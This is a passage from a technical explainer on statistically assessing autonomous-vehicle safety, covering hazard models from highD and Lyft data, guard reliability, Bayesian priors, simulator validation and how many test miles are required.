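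A narrower task makes a guard easier to build and test, and different demands may be hard for a guard that uses another type of sensor. But a guard that misses 0.2% of objects is certainly imperfect, so its pB is 1 and the bound pA × pB becomes pA, which gives the guard no credit. Perfection is more plausible for checks that don't need to perceive other road users, such as whether the vehicle is inside its permitted area, whether a sensor has stopped sending data, or whether a steering command exceeds a fixed limit. These checks cover only some of the ways a vehicle can crash.

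For the rest, the developer has to return to coverage and measure the component and its guard together. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) offers measures for this, including residual hazard, the danger that remains with the guard in place compared with a component that makes no errors, and availability cost, the performance lost to the guard's interventions. Because both measures describe the combined system, the developer doesn't have to assume that the component and guard fail independently. Testers can run both on the same demands, drawn in the proportions of actual use, and count how often they fail together. Showing that joint failures occur on fewer than one demand in 100,000 takes about 300,000 demands without one. A simulator can realistically run that many, but the result applies to the road only if the same demands are hard in both.

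## Modelling hazards on the road

To turn a failure rate per demand into an accident rate, a developer needs to know how often demands occur on the road. Researchers at City St George's, University of London, and Intel Labs model this by letting a vehicle move at random between a few states. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic version, in which an accident requires both a hazard on the road and a failure to deal with it.

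### The basic model

In the model, the vehicle starts in normal driving. When a hazard arises, the perception system either perceives it at once or overlooks it. A perceived hazard almost always passes, but can still end in an accident if the planner or a guard fails. An overlooked hazard can cause an accident, disappear by itself, or be perceived late, which leads to either an accident or normal driving. A separate state represents false alarms. The accident state has no exit, so the model gives the probability that the vehicle has had an accident within a given number of hours.

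Popov and colleagues solve the model numerically. Because accidents are rare, a short formula comes close to their results if it leaves out false alarms:

accidents per hour ≈ h × [(1 − m)g + mq].

Here h is the number of hazards per hour and m is the probability of overlooking one. The probability that a hazard leads to an accident is g if it is correctly perceived and q if it is overlooked.

### What the data supply

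The hazard rate comes from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways that covers about 110,000 vehicles at six sites near Cologne (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018, *The highD Dataset*). Popov and colleagues selected driving at 100 to 130 km/h. They counted a hazard whenever a vehicle would reach the one ahead within five seconds if the following vehicle accelerated at 2 m/s² and the one ahead braked at 2 m/s² or at its current rate. By this definition, two cars travelling at the same speed less than 50 metres apart count as a hazard, so many of the hazards are ordinary close following.

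The recordings contained more than 16,000 hazards, which lasted 4.2 seconds on average, with 18.2 seconds of normal driving between them. That makes 197.4 hazards per hour of normal driving, or about 160 per hour of all driving.

These averages need some caution, because a typical vehicle was in view for only 13.6 seconds. The published excerpt includes an interval of 100 seconds between hazards, which cannot come from one vehicle crossing a 420-metre stretch at motorway speed. Popov and colleagues must have joined the records of different vehicles or counted hazards across the traffic as a whole. Joined records seem more likely, because their averages imply that a vehicle is in a hazard 19% of the time, close to the 17.6% that Oboril and colleagues obtained from the same recordings and speed range.

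The second dataset, Lyft, contains lidar recordings from a car. Popov and colleagues ran a public detector, PointPillars, on it to see how long misses last. No suitable data existed for the remaining quantities, so they did a sensitivity analysis, trying a range of values for each to see how much the result changed.

| Quantity | Values used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards per hour of normal driving | 197.4 | highD |
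| Average length of a hazard | 4.2 seconds | highD |
| Average time a hazard stays overlooked | 0.8 to 3.2 seconds | Lyft, as a rough guide |
| Chance of overlooking a hazard (m) | 0 to 5 in 10,000 | Assumed |
| Chance of an accident while a hazard is overlooked | 1 to 5 in 100,000 | Assumed |
| Chance of an accident after late perception | 1 or 2 in 10,000 | Assumed |
| Chance of an accident after correct perception (g) | 0 to 2 in a million | Assumed |

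With the lowest accident chances in the table, q is about 1.1 in 10,000, most of it from hazards perceived late.

### Overlooked hazards and failed guards

Popov and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one accident in 9,100 hours, which is more than a year of non-stop driving and about a million kilometres. The formula, with 160 hazards an hour, gives similar results:

| Setting | Formula | Published result |
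|---|---|---|
| 1 hazard in 10,000 overlooked, perfect guard | 1.6% | Almost 2% |
| 5 in 10,000 overlooked, perfect guard | 7.7% | 8% |
| Perfect perception, guard fails on 1 hazard in a million | 77% | Above 80% |
| Perfect perception, guard fails on 2 in a million | 95% | Almost 100% |

They also report more than 30% when perception misses one hazard in 1,000, about twice what the formula gives. The higher of their two values for late perception would explain most of the difference.

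A human driver who has one severe accident every 100,000 hours, the benchmark Popov and colleagues adopt, would have a 9% chance of having one within 9,100 hours. The first vehicle is therefore well ahead of that benchmark and the second slightly ahead. They still call safety modest even in the first row, because they compare the result with the distances people drive between deaths and between injuries. A 2% chance in a million kilometres means one accident every 50 million kilometres, which is worse than the human record if the accidents are fatal and better if they only cause injuries.

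The guard result is easy to check. At 197.4 hazards an hour, a vehicle meets about 1.8 million hazards in 9,100 hours. If the guard fails on one in a million, the expected number of accidents is 1.8, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.8), or 0.83. Allowing for the time that the hazards themselves take up reduces the rate to 160 an hour and the chance of an accident to 0.77.

A later talk, *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026), pairs an accident probability of 0.8 with a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, and an accident probability near 1.0 with 10⁻⁶. This cannot be right, because a more reliable guard would then make an accident more likely. The 2022 paper instead pairs 0.8 with 10⁻⁶ and the probability near 1.0 with 2 × 10⁻⁶. At 10⁻⁵, the expected number of accidents would be at least 15, so an accident would be practically certain.

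Popov concludes that unreliable guards have "the most dramatic impact" on safety. They do in these calculations because a guard failure probability of one in a million applies to nearly every hazard, whereas q applies only to the one hazard in 10,000 that perception overlooks. But the conclusion depends on very good perception. Popov and colleagues cite 1% as a measured miss rate, and at that rate overlooked hazards alone would give an 80% chance of an accident, about the same as the failing guard. The chance would also be about 80% if perception overlooked one hazard in 10,000 but 1% of those ended in an accident.

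The probability g also covers more than the guard. It includes every way the vehicle can mishandle a hazard it has perceived, so it combines the planner's failures with the guard's coverage of them.

### Duration and false alarms

Changing how long a hazard stays overlooked from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds made no visible difference, and neither did delays ten times longer. This result, which Popov lists among the less obvious findings, follows from the model's assumption that each overlooked hazard has a fixed chance of causing an accident, however long the vehicle takes to notice it. On a real road, though, a vehicle at 100 km/h covers 22 metres in 0.8 seconds and 89 metres in 3.2 seconds. The simulated car-following tests described earlier, in which long gaps between detections did the most harm, are better evidence on the effect of delay.

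The miss durations may also be too short. Popov and colleagues converted frames to seconds at highD's 25 frames per second, but Oboril and colleagues' figures for Lyft imply a rate of only five. If the misses were counted in Lyft frames, the tested range should have been 4 to 16 seconds.

Popov and colleagues tried false-alarm probabilities of up to 1%, and these had almost no effect either. This result, too, depends largely on their assumption that at most one false alarm in 100,000 causes an accident, and only one in a million when false alarms are most frequent. If a vehicle had one false alarm an hour and one in 100,000 caused an accident, false alarms alone would cause an accident every 100,000 hours, as often as a human driver has a severe one. However, Oboril and colleagues give a reason to expect few serious consequences on motorways. They calculate that a one-second false alarm at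 130 km/h can lead to a severe collision only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 metres away.

### Adding intersections

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to eight driving states. The vehicle is at an intersection or between intersections, fast (above 15 m/s, or 54 km/h) or slow, and braking or not braking. The model uses braking at 2 m/s² or more as a proxy for a hazard, and accidents happen only in the four braking states. An accident is serious if the vehicle is fast and minor if it is slow. The model does not include false alarms.

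The rates of movement between states come from a private dataset of people driving on multi-lane roads at up to 80 km/h. The failure probabilities are again assumptions. The main results for 9,100 hours are:

| Assumed failures | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Planner and guard fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ | 1.2% | Just over 2% |
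| Both kinds, with perception overlooking 1 in 10,000 | 1.8% | 3% |
| As in the row above, but planner and guard ten times better | 0.6% | 1% |

The improvement in the last row cuts accidents only threefold because it does not change the chance of an accident while a hazard is still overlooked. In further runs where no accident could happen during that time, the chance of an accident depended almost entirely on how reliable the planner and guard were after correct perception.

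Popov and colleagues conclude that safety is very sensitive to the planner and guard, as in the basic model. However, the 2022 and 2025 figures are not comparable. In 2022 the failure probability applied to each hazard, and a value of 10⁻⁵ would have made an accident practically certain. The much lower 2025 figures make sense only if 10⁻⁵ is a rate per hour spent braking. At that rate, 9,100 hours of continuous braking would give a 9% chance of an accident, so the published total of about 3% implies that the simulated vehicle brakes about a third of the time.

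This is more than the human drivers did. The published counts and rates imply that they braked about 19% of the time between intersections. The difference probably comes from a shortcut that Popov and colleagues describe in an appendix. They built the model from the average time before each kind of transition and ignored how often each kind occurred. For example, drivers left the state "fast, at an intersection, not braking" 3,111 times, but they did so by starting to brake while still fast and at the intersection only twice. Those two transitions happened quickly, so the model gives this kind the highest rate, and the simulated vehicle takes it about a quarter of the times it leaves that state.

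The shortcut weakens the most practical result, a ranking of where better perception would prevent the most harm. Popov and colleagues rank fast driving between intersections first, then fast driving through them, slow driving through them, and slow driving between them. Speed plausibly matters most, but the order also depends on how much time the vehicle spends in each state, and the model gets those times wrong.

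### From a tolerable accident rate to a requirement

Developers can also use such models in reverse, starting with a tolerable accident rate and working out how reliable each part has to be. Oboril and colleagues divide the tolerable collision rate by the fraction of time a vehicle is in a potentially dangerous situation, which was 19.9% in the highD recordings. The tolerable rate of severe perception misses is therefore about five times the tolerable collision rate, so one collision in 100,000 hours allows one severe miss in about 20,000 hours.

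Oboril and colleagues also estimated how often errors by the PointPillars detector would lead to a collision. In 1.4 hours of Lyft recordings, the detector made three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total. Counting each frame as a separate error gives 12.1 errors an hour (the paper mistakenly says per second) and a collision every 25 minutes. Counting each miss as one error gives a collision every 2.3 hours. They offer these estimates only as an illustration, since a real vehicle would combine several sensors. They also assumed the worst case, in which every missed vehicle was standing still.

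The basic model allows the developer to divide the requirement between perception and the guard. One accident in 100,000 hours, at 160 hazards an hour, is one in 16 million hazards. With q at 1.1 in 10,000, the developer could choose any of these:

| Division of the allowance | Perception may overlook | Planner and guard may fail on |
|---|---|---|
| All to the planner and guard | None | 1 perceived hazard in 16 million |
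| All to perception | 1 hazard in 1,750 | None |
| Half each | 1 hazard in 3,500 | 1 perceived hazard in 32 million |

A target of one accident in a million hours makes every figure ten times stricter. A guard that fails on one hazard in a million, as in the earlier results, would miss even the easier target by a factor of 16.

The requirement on perception looks surprisingly easy to meet. Overlooking one hazard in 1,750 means overlooking one about every 11 hours, whereas Oboril and colleagues allow only one severe miss in 20,000 hours for the same accident rate. Part of the gap arises because they count only misses that could cause a severe collision. The rest comes from q, because they assume that every such miss in a dangerous situation causes a collision, while the basic model assumes that about one overlooked hazard in 9,000 does. If q were actually one in 100, perception could overlook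 only one hazard in 160,000.

The developer therefore has to establish q, which takes far more evidence than testing perception. By the reasoning in the RAND calculation, about 5,200 hazards without a miss, or 33 hours of driving, would show that perception overlooks fewer than one hazard in 1,750. Showing that q is no higher than assumed would take about 27,000 overlooked hazards without an accident, and only a simulator could supply that many. Showing that the planner and guard meet the figure in the first row of the table would take 48 million hazards without a failure, or 300,000 hours of driving, the same time as a direct test of the accident rate.

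### Exponential times and human drivers

Popov and colleagues assume that the time in each state follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of leaving a state does not depend on how long the vehicle has been in it. They chose this distribution because it makes computation fast, and they acknowledge that it fits the highD data poorly. The assumption is probably the least harmful of their simplifications. Popov cites a 1975 result by Littlewood, which shows that when accidents are rare, the overall accident rate depends on the share of time spent in each state and the accident rate in that state, whatever the distribution of the individual stays.

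The use of human driving data matters more. An autonomous vehicle that kept longer gaps would meet fewer of the hazards counted in highD, though it might meet others, such as drivers cutting in. A driver who fails to notice a hazard does not brake, so that hazard would be missing from the intersection data. Krajewski and colleagues filmed only in sunny, windless weather between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., when perception should be at its best. Oboril and colleagues found that the distribution of speeds still changed noticeably with each recording they added, so the sample was too small even for German motorways.

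The models also use the same probabilities for every hazard of a given type. Popov and colleagues recognise that overlooked hazards may differ from the rest, for example by lasting longer. If the hazards that perception tends to overlook were ten times as likely to end in an accident, they would pose ten times the risk at the same miss rate. Popov uses a separate Bayesian model for changes in the mix of driving conditions.

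Popov and colleagues expect manufacturers to estimate many of the unknown probabilities from fleet data. But they point out that once a fleet has driven enough to estimate its accident rate precisely, counting the accidents directly would give a more precise answer than putting the same data through the model. They recommend using the model earlier, when designers are dividing the allowable failures between subsystems or need an initial safety claim to combine with later evidence.

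## Stating a prior on the failure rate

A model of hazards and failures gives a single estimate of the accident rate. A prior must also express how far the true rate might be from that estimate. The following invented example goes through the steps.

Suppose a vehicle meets a hazard that would be fatal without a response 0.01 times a mile, or once in 100 miles. Its developers simulate 20 million such hazards in the proportions they expect on the road. The main driving component misses 200 of them, and the guard misses 2 of those 200. The estimated rate of fatal crashes is

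0.01 × (200 / 20,000,000) × (2 / 200) = 10⁻⁹ per mile,

or one per billion miles, about a tenth of the human rate. The developers measured the guard on the component's own failures, so they do not have to assume that the two fail independently. On the road, the vehicle would need 2 billion miles to meet 20 million hazards.

An assessor can derive a prior from such evidence by propagating the uncertainty in each measured number, looking at how similar systems performed, or stating only a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below some value ε. In practice, an assessor is likely to need something from each method.

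### Uncertainty in the measured numbers

The weakest number in the example is the guard's miss probability, which rests on two misses. Suppose the assessor starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After 2 misses in 200, the posterior is the distribution that statisticians call Beta(3, 199), and 95% of it lies below 3.1%. With the other figures held fixed, the 95% bound on the crash rate is

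0.01 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.031 = 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ per mile.

This is three times the estimate, though still well below the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

The component's miss probability is much better known. With 200 misses, its 95% bound is only about 12% above the estimate. Using both bounds gives 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ with at least 90% confidence, because each bound has a 5% chance of being too low and those chances add up to at most 10%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that ISO 21448 contains this rule in an annex. The paper is a review by researchers in Darmstadt and at the car supplier Continental, which funded the work. The hazard rate needs a bound too, because the crash rate doubles if fatal hazards are twice as common as the developers think.

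Splitting the calculation into component and guard saves no testing here. Two joint failures in 20 million hazards, treated as a single count, also give a bound of 3.1 × 10⁻⁹. The split helps only if developers can test the guard on many more component failures than they would encounter by chance. Betschinske and colleagues discuss such a proposal for automatic emergency braking. It divides needless braking into two steps, a false prediction of a collision and the decision to brake because of it, and estimates the second step by running the current software on recordings from earlier vehicles. The developer must then show that the old recordings produce the same mix of false predictions as the new vehicle would, which Betschinske and colleagues leave as an open problem.

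The cell model of Dong and colleagues propagates uncertainty through thousands of numbers at once. For each cell, the variance of the product of its error rate λᵢ and its probability of use Opᵢ is

V(λᵢOpᵢ) = E(λᵢ)²V(Opᵢ) + E(Opᵢ)²V(λᵢ) + V(λᵢ)V(Opᵢ),

where E is the mean and V the variance. They add these variances and treat the total as normally distributed. The formula assumes that all the estimates are independent, which they admit is hard to justify and largely a mathematical convenience.

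The normal distribution is also a poor choice when failures are few. For the guard in the example, it would put the 95% bound at 2.2% instead of 3.1% and give an 8% probability to a negative miss rate.

### The record of similar systems

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults after long operation. ISO 21448 also allows developers to reduce the test distance by using "knowledge from prior vehicle programmes".

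A prior based on earlier products needs a long record. Under the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to ten successful products, if all n earlier products met the target, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so five successes out of five give 0.857. But to count an earlier vehicle type as a success at 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile, the assessor has to know that it achieved this rate. At 95% confidence, that takes nearly a billion miles without a death for each type, or almost 5 billion for all five. A record is easier to build for a simple guard that developers can verify and reuse in many products.

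The record must also include the failures, because if companies quietly abandon unsafe vehicles, the remaining ones will make the development method look better than it is. Similarity to earlier systems is also hard to establish for software. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes in architecture or function can significantly alter a system's behaviour, and they found no standard method for turning experience with earlier systems into a prior.

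### A probability, a bound and a floor

The third route asks for less. Zhao and colleagues state the prior as two constraints:

P(rate ≤ ε) = θ and P(rate ≥ p) = 1.

Here ε is the engineering goal, θ is the prior confidence that the vehicle meets it, and p is the lowest failure rate that current vehicle technology allows. The constraints do not specify how the probability is distributed on either side of ε.

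In the example, the 95% bound holds only if the model and the simulator are sound. Suppose the assessor sees a 10% chance that one of them misleads, and claims nothing in that case. Then, at ε = 3.1 × 10⁻⁹,

θ = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.855.

Bloomfield and colleagues include this kind of step in their templates, in which the assessor identifies further doubts about a claim's assumptions and lowers the confidence stated for the claim. They describe the arithmetic for combining such doubts as very much a research topic, and expect many assessors to treat it qualitatively.

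The same evidence supports other pairs of values:

| ε, per mile | Probability if the model is sound | θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁹ (the estimate) | 33% | 0.29 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 77% | 0.69 |
| 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 95% | 0.855 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁸ (just below the human rate) | Over 99.99% | 0.90 |

The assessor should have little confidence that the vehicle is as good as the estimate, and no amount of simulation can raise θ above 0.9. With ten times as many simulated hazards and the same proportion of misses, ε would fall to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ at θ = 0.855, but the 10% doubt would remain.

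That 10% doubt is a judgement, and θ depends heavily on it. With a doubt of 30%, θ would be 0.665. The simulator's record could help support the figure. If road data had confirmed all of eight earlier predictions, the rule for successful products would give a probability of 0.9 that the next would also be right. But those predictions would probably concern common events such as near misses, and a simulator that predicts these correctly can still be wrong about the rare cases in which component and guard both fail.

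Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with θ = 0.9 at ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, a hundredth of the human rate. This is a very strong belief, and the evidence in the example would support a θ of only about 0.001 at that ε. Raising θ to 0.855 would take 275 million simulated hazards without a joint failure.

The floor covers accidents that perfect software could not prevent, such as a tyre or engine failing on a motorway. Zhao and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁵ per mile for illustration and suggest estimating the real value from accident statistics. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so 10⁻¹⁵ would mean fewer than one such death every 300 years in the United States, which seems much too low. If mechanical failures caused just 1% of today's road deaths, the floor would be 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, the same as the engineering goal in their illustration. In the example, where the simulator contains no burst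 tyres, this floor would raise ε from 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁹. The floor has more influence after a death in testing, because it is the lowest failure rate that the least favourable prior can assign to a good vehicle.

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks et al., 2020) lists other forms a partial prior can take: an upper limit on the expected failure probability, a probability that the system never fails, and a minimum chance of passing a given number of tests. An upper limit on the expected rate would be useless in the example. If the simulator is misleading, every hazard might be fatal, so the 10% doubt alone allows an expected rate of one death in 1,000 miles.

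### What a full prior adds

Bayesian updating normally starts from a complete distribution, and assessors often pick one for convenience. A seemingly neutral uniform prior on the failure rate per mile gives a 99% probability that the vehicle has a fatal crash more often than once in 100 miles, and nobody would put such a vehicle on the road. The Jeffreys prior, which some regulatory guidance recommends, is chosen by a rule that gives the same result however the assessor expresses the rate. It puts more weight on values near zero than the uniform prior does.

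Before any testing, the uniform prior gives a probability of about 1 in 90 million that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver, and the Jeffreys prior gives about 1 in 15,000. A prior that treats every power of ten between 10⁻¹⁵ and 1 as equally plausible for the failure rate gives 47%. These differences come only from the choice of prior, since none of the three uses any information about the vehicle.

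Enough failures in the test data would make the choice of prior unimportant. The table shows the miles needed for 95% confidence in a bound on the fatality rate. The figures for one and 43 deaths come from Zhao and colleagues.

| Deaths in the test | Bound to show, per mile | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 275 million | 176 million | 36% |
| 1 | 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.15 billion | 0.95 billion | 18% |
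| 43 | 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.40 billion | 6.33 billion | 1% |

If no deaths occur, the Jeffreys prior reduces the testing needed by about 100 million miles, although the assessor has learned nothing more about the vehicle. Betschinske and colleagues object to this reduction and recommend giving every rate equal weight until there is a standard way to include earlier knowledge. Their advice is cautious, but the choice of prior is still arbitrary, because giving equal weight to every rate is very different from giving equal weight to every power of ten. Zhao and colleagues avoid that choice by applying conservative Bayesian inference to a partial prior.

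The uniform prior on the guard's miss probability can be criticised for the same reason, but it does less harm there. A Jeffreys prior would reduce the bound from 3.1% to 2.7%, while a classical calculation, which needs no prior, also gives 3.1%. The choice would matter more if the guard had missed none of the 200 hazards, because the bound would be 1.5% with the uniform prior and just under 1% with the Jeffreys prior. The full posterior also implies that the chance of the guard missing more than 10% of these hazards is less than one in 5 million. Few assessors would defend that claim after 200 cases, and a partial prior does not commit them to it.

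Popov argues against starting from a single failure rate because the risk differs so much between, say, a sunny day and heavy rain. He gives each driving condition its own prior and adds one more for how often the conditions occur. In his illustration with five conditions, the average accident probability per mile ranges from 0.13% to 0.66%. This structure is more realistic, and it means a good record on motorways can't hide how little is known about city streets. However, the assessor must now justify six distributions. The prior for the most dangerous condition is equivalent to starting from a uniform prior and observing one accident in 299 miles, but those miles are hypothetical.

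### Simulated hazards as evidence

The estimate in the example holds only if the simulated hazards occur in the same proportions as real ones. Suppose both joint failures happened in low sun, which made up 1% of the simulated hazards. If low sun accounts for 3% of real hazards, the estimated crash rate triples to 3 × 10⁻⁹, even though every simulated result was correct.

The simulator must also reproduce what the sensors would record and how the vehicle would move. Betschinske and colleagues judge that current models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles are not accurate enough for simulation to replace road testing, since small inaccuracies can greatly affect the result. Replaying recorded sensor data avoids artificial images and is common in the industry. It works when only the software has changed, but a new or repositioned camera can change what the software detects.

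Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose a statistical check on a simulator. Testers estimate the failure probability from road scenarios and from comparable simulated ones, then check whether the estimates agree within a tolerance at a stated confidence. In their hypothetical example, a near miss counts as a failure, the tolerance is 2 percentage points and the required confidence is 95%.

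| Test | Scenarios | Near misses | Rate | Confidence that the estimates agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 500 | 17 | 3.4% | – |
| Simulator | 2,000 | 45 | 2.25% | 83% |
| Simulator, more runs | 4,000 | 102 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 2,000 | 58 | 2.9% | Just over 95% |

The improved simulator passes the check, and the testers run 50,000 scenarios on it. They obtain a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%. This interval covers only uncertainty about the simulator's rate. The road rate is less certain, because the check allowed the simulated and road estimates to differ by up to 2 points, more than ten times the interval's ±0.15-point margin, and because 500 road scenarios are too few to pin down the true road rate.

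The method is harder to apply to deaths. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a small road sample will usually contain no rare failures, so an inaccurate simulator could pass. In the vehicle example, the component misses a hazard about once in 10 million miles, a rate that a large fleet could check. The component and guard fail together only once in a billion miles, so checking the simulator on joint failures would take as much driving as measuring the crash rate directly. Zhao and colleagues therefore want to combine the comparison with evidence about the quality of the simulator's physics and development, but they leave how to do this for future work.

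Their check treats both kinds of simulator error alike, although they point out that the two are not equally serious. A simulated crash that would never happen on a road wastes some engineering time, while a real danger that the simulator doesn't reproduce could kill someone.

### Scenario tests and when to stop

In scenario-based testing, developers choose situations they expect to be difficult and run them in a simulator, on a test track or on the road. Popov doubts that success in difficult scenarios is enough to demonstrate safety. Developers choose the scenarios on a best-effort basis, so they can overlook some, and it is unclear what safety claim the results support or with what confidence.

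Zhao and colleagues (2025) define the claim as the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from actual use. This is an average over scenario types weighted by the operational profile, just as the cell model averages over cells. A test programme that covers every type but ignores how often each one occurs cannot establish this probability. Coverage shows which situations were tested, but the remaining risk could still be high or low. Betschinske and colleagues found no published threshold for sufficient coverage. They add that testers usually sample speeds and distances at intervals and assume that the vehicle behaves similarly in between, which is not always true.

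Scenario tests may still be the better way to find faults, but this too depends on the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues compare them with random driving for a vehicle that has a single fault. Suppose the fault causes a failure in one scenario in 10,000, all of one type, and the developers can run 10,000 tests. Random testing has a 37% chance of missing the fault. Scenario testing divides the tests equally among 100 scenario types. If the affected type makes up 0.1% of driving, one in ten tests of that type will fail, and 100 tests will almost certainly find the fault. But if the type makes up 10% of driving, only one test in 1,000 will fail, and the chance of missing the fault is 90%.

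The faults that testers find may also rarely cause failures. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of these would make a test report look impressive but hardly change the failure rate.

Testers also need to decide in advance when to stop. Suppose they plan to drive 275 million miles without a death, but extend the test to 435 million miles if one death occurs, as the RAND method requires. Each test on its own would pass a vehicle no safer than a human driver 5% of the time. With the option to extend, such a vehicle passes 7.6% of the time. Sequential tests allow for repeated looks at the data, but they rarely shorten the minimum distance. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, a sequential test can shorten it only if the developer accepts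 at least a 92% chance of failing a vehicle that is good enough. Statisticians disagree about how far Bayesian methods avoid the problem of deciding when to stop after seeing the data.

Reusing test cases by mistake is easier in simulation. If the developers in the example repaired the guard and reran it on the same 200 hazards, it might miss none, and ε would appear to fall to 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. But they would have known those hazards when they repaired it, so they would need new ones to measure the improvement.

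### Attempts to derive θ

There is no validated general method yet for converting detector scores into θ. The example avoids this problem by assuming that the developers can simulate whole hazards and observe whether the vehicle responds. A developer who knows only that the detector's recall is 0.87 would first need to know how the misses cluster, what circumstances make them dangerous, and how well the guard covers them.

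The 2020 framework by Zhao, Banks and colleagues includes a rare attempt to derive both θ and ε from checks on a neural network. A verification tool proves that the network's answer stays the same within a small distance of each known input. If these safe regions cover all but a fraction ε of the inputs, and all inputs are equally likely, the error probability is at most ε. θ is the assessor's confidence that the tool works correctly and that neighbouring inputs always have the same true label.

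Zhao and colleagues illustrate the argument with inputs along a line, where it is clear. For camera images, safe regions around even millions of pictures would cover almost none of the possible inputs, so ε would be close to 1. Zhao and colleagues also try to link each stage of development to a part of the network's error. For example, choosing a better architecture reduces the gap between the best network of that design and the best possible classifier. They do not know how to quantify most of these links, and expect to need expert judgement and records of networks developed in similar ways.

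Another approach is to fit a distribution to the most extreme values of a near-miss measure, such as time to collision, and extrapolate to actual collisions. Betschinske and colleagues review studies of ordinary driving in which the resulting estimates agreed with accident statistics and required far less distance than a conventional test. The estimates also varied a good deal with the choice of measure. The method could provide an ε for a whole vehicle, but the assessor would still have to judge how likely the extrapolation is to hold.

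According to the 2025 paper on scenario testing, finding suitable priors for autonomous vehicles and translating them into beliefs about failure per scenario is an open problem that depends on the case. In April 2026, Popov was still developing a model to connect scenario tests with an accident rate and said he knew of no work on the risk from difficult scenarios that developers overlook.

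## Updating the prior with test miles

After settling on θ and ε, an assessor must work out how much the test miles should change confidence in the vehicle. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, proved a theorem that gives the lowest confidence consistent with θ and ε. Zhao and colleagues (2020) extended the theorem and worked through more cases.

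### Bayes' rule and the least favourable prior

Let x be a possible value of the failure rate per mile. If miles are independent, a vehicle with that rate produces a given record of k failures in n miles with probability xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Bayes' rule weights each possible rate by this probability. If G is the prior distribution, the confidence that the rate is no higher than a claimed bound p is

P(rate ≤ p | k failures in n miles) = ∫₀ᵖ xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dG(x) / ∫₀¹ xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dG(x).

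The numerator is the total weight of the rates that satisfy the claim, and the denominator is the total weight of all rates.

The assessor does not have a full G, only the probability θ that the rate is at or below ε and a floor, written f here because p now stands for the claimed bound. Infinitely many priors satisfy these two constraints. Conservative Bayesian inference finds the least favourable one in three steps when ε is below p:

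1. Rates between ε and p satisfy the claim, so any probability there raises the confidence. The constraints do not require any, so the least favourable prior moves it all above p.
2. The probability θ has to stay between f and ε. The least favourable prior puts all of it on the rate in that range that makes the test record least likely.
3. The remaining 1 − θ goes on the rate above p that makes the test record most likely.

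Each share of the probability ends up on a single rate because spreading it over several rates would only average their likelihoods, and an average cannot fall outside the range of the values being averaged.

In a test without failures, the likelihood is (1 − x)ⁿ, which falls as the failure rate x rises. The least favourable prior therefore puts probability θ at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, so the vehicle either just meets the engineering goal or just misses the claim. An assessor can use this prior without believing it, because every other prior that satisfies the constraints gives at least as much confidence.

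### Miles without a death

With the probability on two points, the integrals reduce to two terms. The confidence c after n miles without a failure is

c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

It is easier to solve for n after turning the confidence into odds:

c / (1 − c) = [θ / (1 − θ)] × [(1 − ε) / (1 − p)]ⁿ.

The prior odds are multiplied by a factor that grows with every mile. For rates this small, the logarithm of (1 − ε)/(1 − p) is almost exactly p − ε. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

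n ≈ [ln((1 − θ)/θ) + ln(c/(1 − c))] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues take the human fatality rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ as the bound, an engineering goal a hundred times lower, and a required confidence of 95%. With a strong prior of θ = 0.9, the distance is

n ≈ (−2.197 + 2.944) / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles,

a quarter of the 275 million in the RAND calculation. With a weak prior of θ = 0.1, the first logarithm changes sign and the distance is 476 million miles.

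In the invented example, 20 million simulated hazards supported θ = 0.855 at ε = 3.1 × 10⁻⁹. The calculation there is

n ≈ (−1.774 + 2.944) / (7.8 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 150 million miles.

The vehicle would need a little over half the RAND distance. The next table shows how the distance depends on θ for both engineering goals.

| Prior confidence θ | Miles needed, ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Miles needed, ε = 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
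|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 476 million | 659 million |
| 0.5 | 273 million | 377 million |
| 0.7 | 194 million | 269 million |
| 0.9 | 69 million | 96 million |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

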